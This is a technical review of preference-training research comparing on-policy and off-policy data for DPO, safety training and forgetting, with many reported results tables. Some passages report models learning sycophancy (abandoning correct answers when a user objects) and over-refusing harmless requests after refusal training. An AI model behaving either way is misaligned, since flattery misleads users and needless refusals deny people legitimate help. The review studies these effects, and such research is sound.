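The forward step raises B's logit most because B is furthest below its target. The reverse step mostly raises A, which the policy already produces often, and takes more probability away from C. This is mode-seeking behavior, in which the policy concentrates its probability early on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over all of them. Both objectives have the same solution here, but the difference matters because developers stop training long before reaching it.

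The factor $p(y)$ in the reverse formula also means that a good response's logit hardly moves if the policy almost never gives that response. Mode-seeking therefore explains why a policy quickly exploits good answers it sometimes produces, but not how it finds new ones.

The argument for DPO on a fixed dataset is that lowering the probability of a rejected response moves much of that probability to the responses that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this shift the squeezing effect and regard it as a danger. Whether it helps depends on whether the model's most likely response is a good one.

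### Why offline training falls behind

In Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback method, a second language model labels fresh pairs from the policy at every step. The procedure isn't specific to DPO, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the same algorithm with IPO's squared loss and with a hinge loss. Guo and colleagues saw offline DPO's win rate on summaries drop late in training, which shows that training on fresh data can be steadier but doesn't explain why.

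Tang and colleagues designed their experiments to explain why online training outperforms offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. The online policy trained on its own fresh samples, labelled by a smaller model that had learned from the same relabelled data. The online policy therefore had no extra information about preferences, and its labels were less accurate than the offline policy's. Both policies used the IPO loss, and the researchers compared their win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model.

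The researchers tuned the settings of the offline version but not the online version. They had also fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in the datasets, so the offline text was already familiar to it. Online training still reached higher peak performance on every dataset, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a narrower one for chat and harmlessness.

One possible explanation was that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise. Training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the original dataset, except on chat, where it nearly matched online training. Heavy shuffling hurt performance a lot, though light shuffling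 did not.

This suggests that a pair is most useful when the policy being trained still resembles the one that generated it. Explanations based only on coverage, such as the theory of Kim and colleagues, have trouble explaining this result because shuffling doesn't change which responses the data covers. That theory assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, in which case the order of the pairs within the dataset would not matter. Real training takes a limited number of steps and can go wrong before it reaches that minimum.

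Another explanation was that the original responses were too poor. The failure of pairs from the final online policy, described earlier, counts against it.

Tang and colleagues also considered whether offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. When they used the policies' implicit rewards to rank pairs, offline policies were less accurate than separate preference models, peaking at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of its answers. Online policies ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time, yet wrote better answers than offline policies that ranked them well. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor way to monitor preference training.

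The gap also persisted when the researchers used a loss closer to supervised fine-tuning and when they made the policy larger. The models were T5s that are small by current standards, so the result for larger policies is weak evidence about today's systems.

### Three models, two rounds

The experiments so far mostly compare a model's fresh samples with older ones or with data of similar quality. Sun and colleagues used data from other models, which were often much stronger than the one being trained. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, trying every order of on-policy and off-policy data. PairRM, a small pairwise ranking model, labelled all the pairs. The second round used the first round's model as its reference. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

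| Round one | Round two | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

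Llama-3 gained more from on-policy data every time. Phi-2 did better with off-policy data, and a first round of on-policy training made it worse. Zephyr gained most from off-policy data in the first round. In the second round, it gained 12.5 points from on-policy data, but only if the first round had been off-policy. After an on-policy first round, off-policy data was again the better choice.

The comparison slightly favoured the off-policy data because its pairs had been chosen using ratings. Each off-policy pair contained the answer that GPT-4 had rated highest of four and one of the other three. PairRM then relabelled these pairs. The on-policy pairs were two ordinary samples from Zephyr. Rejection sampling from eight or sixteen of Zephyr's own answers might have narrowed the gap in round one.

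Length may also have affected the results. Zephyr's answers initially averaged 824 characters. They averaged 1,903 after a round of training on outside data, but only 1,278 after a round on its own data. The win rate corrects for length, but a model that has learned to answer more fully may be better for other reasons.

### The two-stage hypothesis

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model does not yet reflect the scorer's preferences well enough to produce good answers by itself, so it needs varied outside data. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it can already produce good answers and learns most from high-quality data, which its own samples can provide.

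They tested this on Zephyr with pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses come from one model, as in on-policy data. They measured variety by the difference in log-probability between the two responses, which was smaller for the Llama-3 pairs than for UltraFeedback. The Llama-3 answers were of higher quality, winning 59% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's chosen answers.

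| Data | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3's answers | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr's own answers | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

Zephyr's own answers and Llama-3's had nearly the same effect in round one, so authorship alone can't explain why UltraFeedback did better. In round two, Zephyr's own answers did four points better than Llama-3's, which may reflect a real on-policy advantage. The small gain from UltraFeedback in round two is weaker evidence for a change of stage, because the model had already trained on those pairs once and a second pass would probably help less even if there were no stages.

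To predict which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues compare its answers with those in the outside dataset. For each of 2,000 prompts, they take two responses from each source and use PairRM to judge all four cross-pairings. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, they class the model as being in the fine-tuning stage, where it should use its own data. The test, which the paper derives from a longer argument about text distributions, takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO.

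Sun and colleagues applied the test at 15 starting points, covering the SFT version and both first-round versions of each of five models. It correctly identified the better data source in 14 cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, when its own answers won 58% of comparisons but outside data still helped more. They attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's answers, which GPT-4 had preferred only 46% of the time.

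That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the 15 cases came from Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Their win rates stayed below 10%, and the two data sources finished only 0.2 to 2.4 points apart. Pythia's win rate fell in the first round with either source. Only Zephyr changed stages, since Llama-3 was always in one and these three models were always in the other. The experiments support checking a model's answers against the alternatives before choosing a data source, but they are weak evidence for two distinct stages. Sun and colleagues suggest that a gradual blend of data might work better than a switch.

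Their conclusion seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy data most useful when good answers are rare. But Tajwar and colleagues compared fresh samples with stale ones from the same model, while this study compared them with GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 can supply good answers that are missing from a weak model's fresh samples, which the model's stale samples can't do. For a weak model, fresh samples may therefore be better than its old ones and still worse than a stronger model's.

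### Weak outside data

Outside data can improve a model even when it comes from weaker models. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn more from a clear difference in quality between two responses than from either response alone. They removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. DPO raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. In the experiment described earlier, the same model reached 64.3 when its own answers were the chosen ones. The prompts differed, but the model gained no visible advantage from writing the chosen answers itself.

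The method also works with very weak teachers. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored an average of 11.4 points lower than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 11 benchmarks. Training the Tülu model to prefer this Qwen model's answers to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter version still raised Tülu's score by 2.1 points.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier. The correct labels depend on a direction $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between its own direction and $\theta^*$. Preference training moves the student towards the better teacher $c$ and away from the worse one $r$. This moves the student along $\theta^*$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever $c$ is better than $r$, even if both teachers are bad. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the teachers are right 60% and 53% of the time, yet training on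 their difference can improve a student that is right 80% of the time. The teachers' errors also move the student perpendicular to $\theta^*$. In high dimensions this movement rarely aligns with the student's own errors, but the teachers' errors build up if training goes on too long.

Like the Olmo 3 developers, Geng and colleagues treated the larger model's answer as the better one. For the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, GPT-4o's labels matched this rule on 80.5% of pairs. Using those labels instead of the rule gave a slightly lower average score (62.9 against 63.4).

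Weak outside data is therefore often good enough. Geng and colleagues did not compare their recipe with pairs selected from the Tülu model's own samples, so they don't show that their recipe is better. Pairs from the largest Qwen models made the Tülu model worse, and the probability of both responses in each pair fell during training. They suggest that the model may have been learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

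### Rejected answers from smaller models

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to using on-policy rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They first trained each model to imitate correct solutions by GPT-4o, then applied DPO on 24,248 new problems. GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, and every rejected answer failed at least one test. The comparison varied only which model wrote the rejected answers. The table shows the share of sampled solutions that worked on 5,000 held-out problems.

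| Training after imitation | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| More imitation | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| DPO, student's own rejects | 52.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| DPO, rejects from the student before imitation | 54.6% | 59.6% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| DPO, rejects from smaller models | 57.4–58.5% | 61.6–62.6% | 64.7–65.5% | 66.7–67.5% |

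Rejected responses from every smaller model worked better than the student's own, which left the 7B and 14B models worse than before DPO. Part of this damage appeared only with random sampling. When the three larger students always chose the most probable token, DPO on their own rejected responses improved them by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and smaller models' rejected responses were only slightly better.

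Pan and colleagues' theorem would imply that training on pairs with off-policy chosen answers and on-policy rejected answers has roughly the same effect as more imitation training. The 7B and 14B students did clearly worse than that. Filtering may explain the difference, because the theorem doesn't cover rejected answers selected for being wrong.

Cai and colleagues found that rejected answers worked better when the student considered them less likely. To check that this didn't depend only on which model wrote the answers, they drew eight candidates per problem from each source model and selected either likely or unlikely ones, matching length and the share of tests passed. Unlikely rejected answers worked better for every source. With the 1.5-billion-parameter source, the 14B student solved 63.1% of problems when trained with unlikely rejected answers and 61.9% with likely ones.

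This looks like the opposite of the squeezing account, in which improbable rejected responses do the most harm, but the two cover different ranges of probability. Under the 14B student, tokens in the least likely natural rejects had a typical probability of 68%, compared with 92% for tokens in its own rejects, and both kinds are plausible code. A nearly correct response from the student shares most of its content with a correct answer, so making it less likely can also make the correct parts less likely. Razin and colleagues' work on similar responses is consistent with this. At the improbable extreme, using random text as the rejected answer was hardly better than more imitation for the three larger students.

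It is less clear what the students learned. When Cai and colleagues paired each problem with a rejected answer written for a different problem, the 14B student still kept about 60% of the gain over random text. It kept some of the gain even when they also shuffled the code tokens in those mismatched answers. Much of the benefit therefore didn't come from correcting mistakes on the given problem. Since GPT-4o always wrote the chosen answer and a smaller model wrote the rejected one, the student may partly have learned to avoid general features of weak code, which happens to help on this benchmark.

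The experiment shows that training a student model on its own mistakes is unreliable when the correct answers come from another source. It doesn't test pairs in which the student generates both answers.

### When a model's own data does harm

Pan and colleagues found that mixing in 10% on-policy pairs helped, but they tested no share above 20%. Cai and colleagues mixed rejected answers from the 14B student before imitation with those from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the student's share from 0% to 100%. When all the rejected answers came from Llama, 63.3% of solutions worked. The figure fell to 62.7%, 62.0% and 61.6% as the student's share rose to 25%, 50% and 75%, and to 59.7% when the student wrote them all. Replacing a quarter of the student's rejected answers with Llama's therefore recovered about half the loss. Cai and colleagues also cite work by Li and Khashabi in which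 the effect of mixing complete pairs depended on the task.

A stable run can still end with a lower score, but Tajwar and colleagues did see instability in some runs with the freshest samples, mainly in the average-length task, where on-policy data helped little anyway. The clearest collapse is in Sun and colleagues' tests with SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss. Llama-3 reached 28.9% after a round of training on outside data, then fell to 12.7% after a round of training on its own. The amount of on-policy data can't be the whole cause, because two on-policy rounds with the same loss took the model to 39.5%. With DPO, the same sequence of data sources raised Llama-3 from 27.7% to 40.6%.

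## Safety training on a model's own answers

Safety training is meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, the model can lower the DPO loss by distinguishing their styles, without learning anything about harm.

### Authorship as a shortcut

Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports high accuracy for classifiers trained to identify which model wrote a text. In *Style over Substance* (2026), which examines preference data about descriptions of emotions, a classifier based on word frequencies identified the source system 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

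Who wrote an answer can predict its label better than whether the answer is safe. Suppose one author wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, and 90% of the chosen answers to harmful requests are refusals, compared with 30% of the rejected ones. Guessing the labels only from whether each answer is a refusal would be 80% accurate, by the formula of Curci and colleagues. Recognising the author would give the right label every time, even when both answers refuse.

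The cue can also be missing from the overall statistics. Suppose the chosen model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the rejected model does the reverse. If the dataset is split evenly between the two subjects, headings are equally common among chosen and rejected answers overall, but within each subject their presence or absence still predicts the label 80% of the time.

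### Seven sources of safety data

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of safety data for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained each model on each dataset for three epochs.

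GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

| Chosen / rejected answers | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's chosen / own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's / own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
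| Larger model's / own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Best / worst from a pool of 6 models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
| Best / worst from a pool of 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| SafeRLHF's pairs, labelled by people | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Best / worst of own | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

The smaller pool contained the six models themselves, and the larger one added GPT-4o and four bigger open models. A reward model picked the best and worst answers from both pools and from each model's own samples.

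Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. The three datasets that always preferred an outside answer to the model's own gave the highest rates, and the pools and human-labelled pairs fell in between. The researchers reached the same conclusion with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The source of the data seemed to matter much less for general abilities. When Wang and colleagues built the datasets from UltraFeedback prompts instead, each model's average over five multiple-choice benchmarks varied by at most two points, and they conclude that the problem is specific to safety. However, some individual scores changed much more. Mistral v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on the original pairs, but 37% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 39% to 50%. Fixed pairs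 of authors also did poorly in the experiments of Curci and colleagues on mathematics and instruction following, so the shortcut probably affects more than safety.

### From a low loss to unsafe answers

The first sign of a shortcut was that the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were chosen and the model's own were rejected. It declined slowly when all the answers were the model's own. At a loss of 0.01, a pair has a margin of about 4.6 and a gradient weight of only 0.01. If the policy reached that margin by distinguishing GPT-4o's answers from its own, there is almost no gradient left for it to learn about harm.

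Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using a weighted sum of each response's features. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's responses close to 1 and nearly all responses from the model being trained close to 0. When the chosen and rejected responses both came from that model, their scores overlapped.

Across the datasets and models, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well at telling the two answers apart. The researchers suggest that a policy can rely on style when the answers are very easy to tell apart, and that answers that are very hard to tell apart hardly differ in safety.

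The classifier's success shows that the data contains an easy cue to the labels, but not that the policy used this cue or that the cue is a bad one. If every chosen answer refuses and every rejected answer complies, a classifier can separate them perfectly by detecting refusals, which is what the policy should learn. A more direct test would check which answer the trained policy favours when style and safety conflict, for example between a harmful answer in GPT-4o's style and a refusal in the policy's own style.

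Wang and colleagues also tried to remove likely cues from the pairs that combined SafeRLHF's chosen answers with a model's own. Matching average lengths lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 49%, removing stray formatting marks raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers gave 53%. Either the policy used a subtler cue or something else caused the failure.

### Evidence that policies absorb an author's traits

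Curci and colleagues offer some support for the shortcut explanation. They trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, excluding length, to separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. During DPO, policies trained on answers from a fixed pair of models ranked their training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than policies trained on many models' answers, but improved less on benchmarks.

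The researchers then drew answers from nine models, which should weaken the cue. They ranked the models by benchmark results and used no judge for individual answers. Three of the four models they trained had a larger average gain than with fixed pairs. For Gemma2-2B, the gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

Swapping the preference labels gives stronger evidence about what the policy learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3-32B did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training OLMo-3-7B to prefer the larger model's responses over the smaller model's raised its rate from about 12% to 35%, while training it on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%.

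The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the training data, so the policy must have learned it from more general differences between the two authors. SFT on the chosen responses had less than half the effect of DPO.

Useful traits can transfer too. *Olmo 3* reports strong gains in mathematics and coding from DPO on pairs with Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, although SFT on the chosen responses lowered every score. Training on pairs whose responses come from two different sources therefore teaches a model both wanted and unwanted differences, and safety training suffers when the unwanted ones are easier to learn.

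### Unchecked labels and a small test

The results of Wang and colleagues also fit another explanation, that the models may have learned to distinguish chosen from rejected answers by their source. Training on SafeRLHF's human-labelled pairs gave an average attack success rate of 26% across the six models. Keeping the chosen answers but replacing the rejected ones with the model's own raised it to 57%. The human-labelled pairs were entirely off-policy, so off-policy data alone can't explain the failure. Authorship is a less reliable cue in those pairs than in the mixed ones, because answers from one source can be either chosen or rejected.

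But the replacement removed the check that the rejected answer was worse. The models had already gone through safety training and had probably learned to refuse some of the requests. Whenever a model refused, its refusal became a rejected response and DPO made it less likely. Even when the chosen answer was also a refusal, this could shift probability to harmful answers, as it did when Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates collapse. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model decides whether the outside answer is better, but their full table of safety results doesn't include those versions.

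*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) shows that mixed pairs can work when every rejected answer is known to be harmful. The paper trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer Gemini's refusals to its own harmful answers. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 32% to 73% on prompts about a demographic group absent from the training data, and from 6% to 39% on an unfamiliar type of attack. This is evidence against a general rule that refusals from another model fail, though the paper compares the trained model with the same model before this training, not with a version trained on its own refusals.

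*More is Less* also tested only 100 requests, so an attack success rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points. That error is too small to explain the gap of about 40 points between training on the model's own pairs and training on pairs that always preferred an outside answer. The advantage over the pool of 11 models is much less certain, since it averaged eight points and was three points or less for half the models.

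A second measure doesn't show this advantage. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases. By this measure, training on the larger pool worked at least as well as training on the model's own answers for all six models. But phrase matching is crude. After training on the smaller pool, Mistral v0.1 had an 89% attack success rate by phrase matching, while GPT-4o rated only 3% of the answers fully harmful.

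All the main results come from one judge and one benchmark, and the example Wang and colleagues print is an undisguised harmful request. They also give no attack success rates for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the mixed pairs damaged earlier safety training or merely failed to improve on it. A low attack success rate also does not show whether a model recognises harm or refuses everything.

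### Models that rarely give a safe answer

A model can supply its own chosen answers only if it sometimes answers safely. If it refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, eight samples will include at least one refusal only about 8% of the time. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a procedure that draws eight samples per prompt and discards prompts whose samples are all safe or all unsafe. This avoids useless pairs, but it also removes the requests the model handles worst.

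Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, show how the difficulty grows. Let $\alpha$ be the model's probability of giving an answer that a safety filter accepts, and let $\pi^+_{\text{ref}}$ be the model's own distribution restricted to those answers. Any policy $\pi$ that gives only accepted answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^+_{\text{ref}})$$

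The last term is zero when $\pi = \pi^+_{\text{ref}}$, so imitating the model's own safe answers is the smallest change that makes all its answers pass the filter. The size of that change is $-\log\alpha$, which is 0.7 nats if half the answers are safe, 4.6 if 1% are, and infinite if none are.

To get more refusals, Lee and colleagues added an instruction telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They then fine-tuned the model on the accepted answers with the SFT loss. To measure failures, they averaged the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless requests. For Qwen3-8B, this average fell from 19.6% to 4.5%, compared with 15.4% after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger teacher model.

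Filtering without the instruction left Qwen3-8B at 21.3%. That version kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time would pass 3% of the time, so the filter mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well.

Training on a model's own answers did not always give the lower failure rate. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate was 19.1% with its own answers and 13.6% with STAR-1, although STAR-1 also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6%. Training on a model's own answers also depends on earlier training having taught the model to recognise harm. Li and colleagues used a similar instruction to obtain refusals for DPO pairs. Answers obtained this way are only loosely on-policy, because the model wrote them in response to a different prompt from the one used in training.

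Models sometimes fail to refuse a request even when instructed to. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual political questions. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the harmful prompts. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

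Training on the resulting refusals raised the model's refusal rate on such requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. A model can therefore learn to refuse based on a surface cue even when it is trained on its own refusals.

Adding harmless requests with suitable answers reduced false refusals, especially when the model wrote those answers. In one comparison, replacing outside answers with the model's own lowered false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% but led to slightly more harmful answers elsewhere. The researchers checked the model's own answers but not the outside ones, so who wrote the answers may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test, they added harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. False refusals of borderline prompts fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals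 fell only from 92% to 88%.

Preference training alone does not teach some models to refuse harmful requests. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model that complied with such requests. They ran DPO with the model's own refusals as the chosen answers and its own harmful answers as the rejected ones. The model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

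The average implicit reward of the chosen refusals had reached 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, this corresponds to making a refusal about 5,000 times as likely. A refusal that started with a probability of one in a trillion would rise only to about one in 200 million. Two attempts with outside pairs also failed to make the models safe, so the source of the pairs was probably not the main obstacle. SFT on refusals mixed with helpful answers worked much better. The second version of the model then refused 97% of 218 new harmful requests and wrongly refused 9% of 184 legitimate ones.

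## Keeping earlier abilities during further training

A language model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so training on a new task can damage abilities that the task doesn't involve. Training on the model's own samples may limit this damage, because the model can improve without changing much. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between reinforcement learning and SFT, so applying it to DPO with self-generated pairs is partly inference.

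### Near and distant solutions

Suppose a prompt from the new task has four possible answers, three right and one wrong. Any policy that never gives the wrong answer solves the task perfectly, but some of these policies are much further from the starting model than others.

| Policy | A (right) | B (right) | C (right) | D (wrong) | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 9% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
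| Own right answers, in their original proportions | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| A, B and C equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 1.54 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.61 |

Sampling from the starting model and discarding wrong answers gives a policy 0.69 nats from that model. No other policy that always answers correctly is closer, as Lee and colleagues showed for safe answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the same for any right-or-wrong reward. Imitating an author who always writes C gives the most distant policy in the table and doesn't improve accuracy. A scorer that prefers A to the other right answers also moves the policy farther than necessary, so the proof covers right-or-wrong checks but not best-of-N selection with a reward model.

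The paper also proves that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest perfect policy, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient class of policies, which neural networks generally don't form.

Outside text can require a large shift because it can contain many tokens that the model considers unlikely while being confident about a different one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found many such tokens in SFT data but few in the model's own samples. Leaving the most extreme ones out of the loss helped the model keep more of its general abilities.

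### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

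The language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed when it learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell when it learned through SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. The researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for any even digit, so many different policies could achieve perfect accuracy. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of this ability it lost.

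The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both SFT and reinforcement learning. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. These KL figures use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the starting model's outputs. The usual training penalty averages over the new policy's outputs, and that version explained 93% in the digit experiment.

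Shenfeld and colleagues found a case where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's own distribution and used them for SFT. They still cannot explain why a large shift on a new task disrupts performance on old ones.

Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning preserves more earlier abilities because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry task, a simplified version that only imitated the current policy's correct answers preserved about as much as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, does lower the probability of wrong answers, but it caused about as much forgetting as SFT when both responses in each pair came from outside the model. A preference loss is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The experiment did not include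 SimPO with pairs of the model's own responses, which would have been the closest test of on-policy DPO.

### How fresh the samples need to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared the same two approaches on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

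| Model and method | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.5 / −36.4 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | +7.5 / +0.8 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | +60.4 / +0.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | +10.4 / −29.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +24.2 / −5.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, REINFORCE | +11.9 / +0.1 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
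| Qwen-2.5-7B, GRPO | +29.2 / +0.3 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +17.0 / −0.2 |

GRPO differs from SFT in more than its data, so the researchers removed its other features separately. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt as GRPO does, often learned less but also forgot little. On-policy data is therefore the most likely reason for GRPO's lower forgetting. Chen and colleagues attribute this benefit to mode-seeking, though in their simulations reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from the model's existing behaviour.

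On-policy data helped much less when it came only from the starting model. The researchers sampled five answers per prompt from that model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. After this training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. The correct samples approximate the policy closest to the starting model that always answers correctly, so the training target was probably not the problem. Repeated training on a small, fixed set can move a model well past the distribution the set came from.

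Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch prevented most of this forgetting. In tests with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this version of SFT was at least as accurate on new tasks as SFT on outside answers, and it caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. If the result carries over to DPO, sampling new answers every round should preserve more abilities than training for a long time on a single batch.

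### Restoring lost behaviour

Some new knowledge can't come from a model's own samples. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an attempt to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of internal company documents. Training on the documents damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, so the company tried to restore that ability.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
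|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own answers to general prompts. Training on these answers preserved chat abilities better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, but no mixture fully preserved the original IFEval score.

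In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token. Here the student was the model trained on documents, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The score for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Training favours tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes at every token, while a right-or-wrong reward gives one signal for the whole answer. The company used general chat prompts at this stage, yet the student also improved on questions about the documents. This recovery depended on a teacher that still had the lost behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of on-policy sampling.

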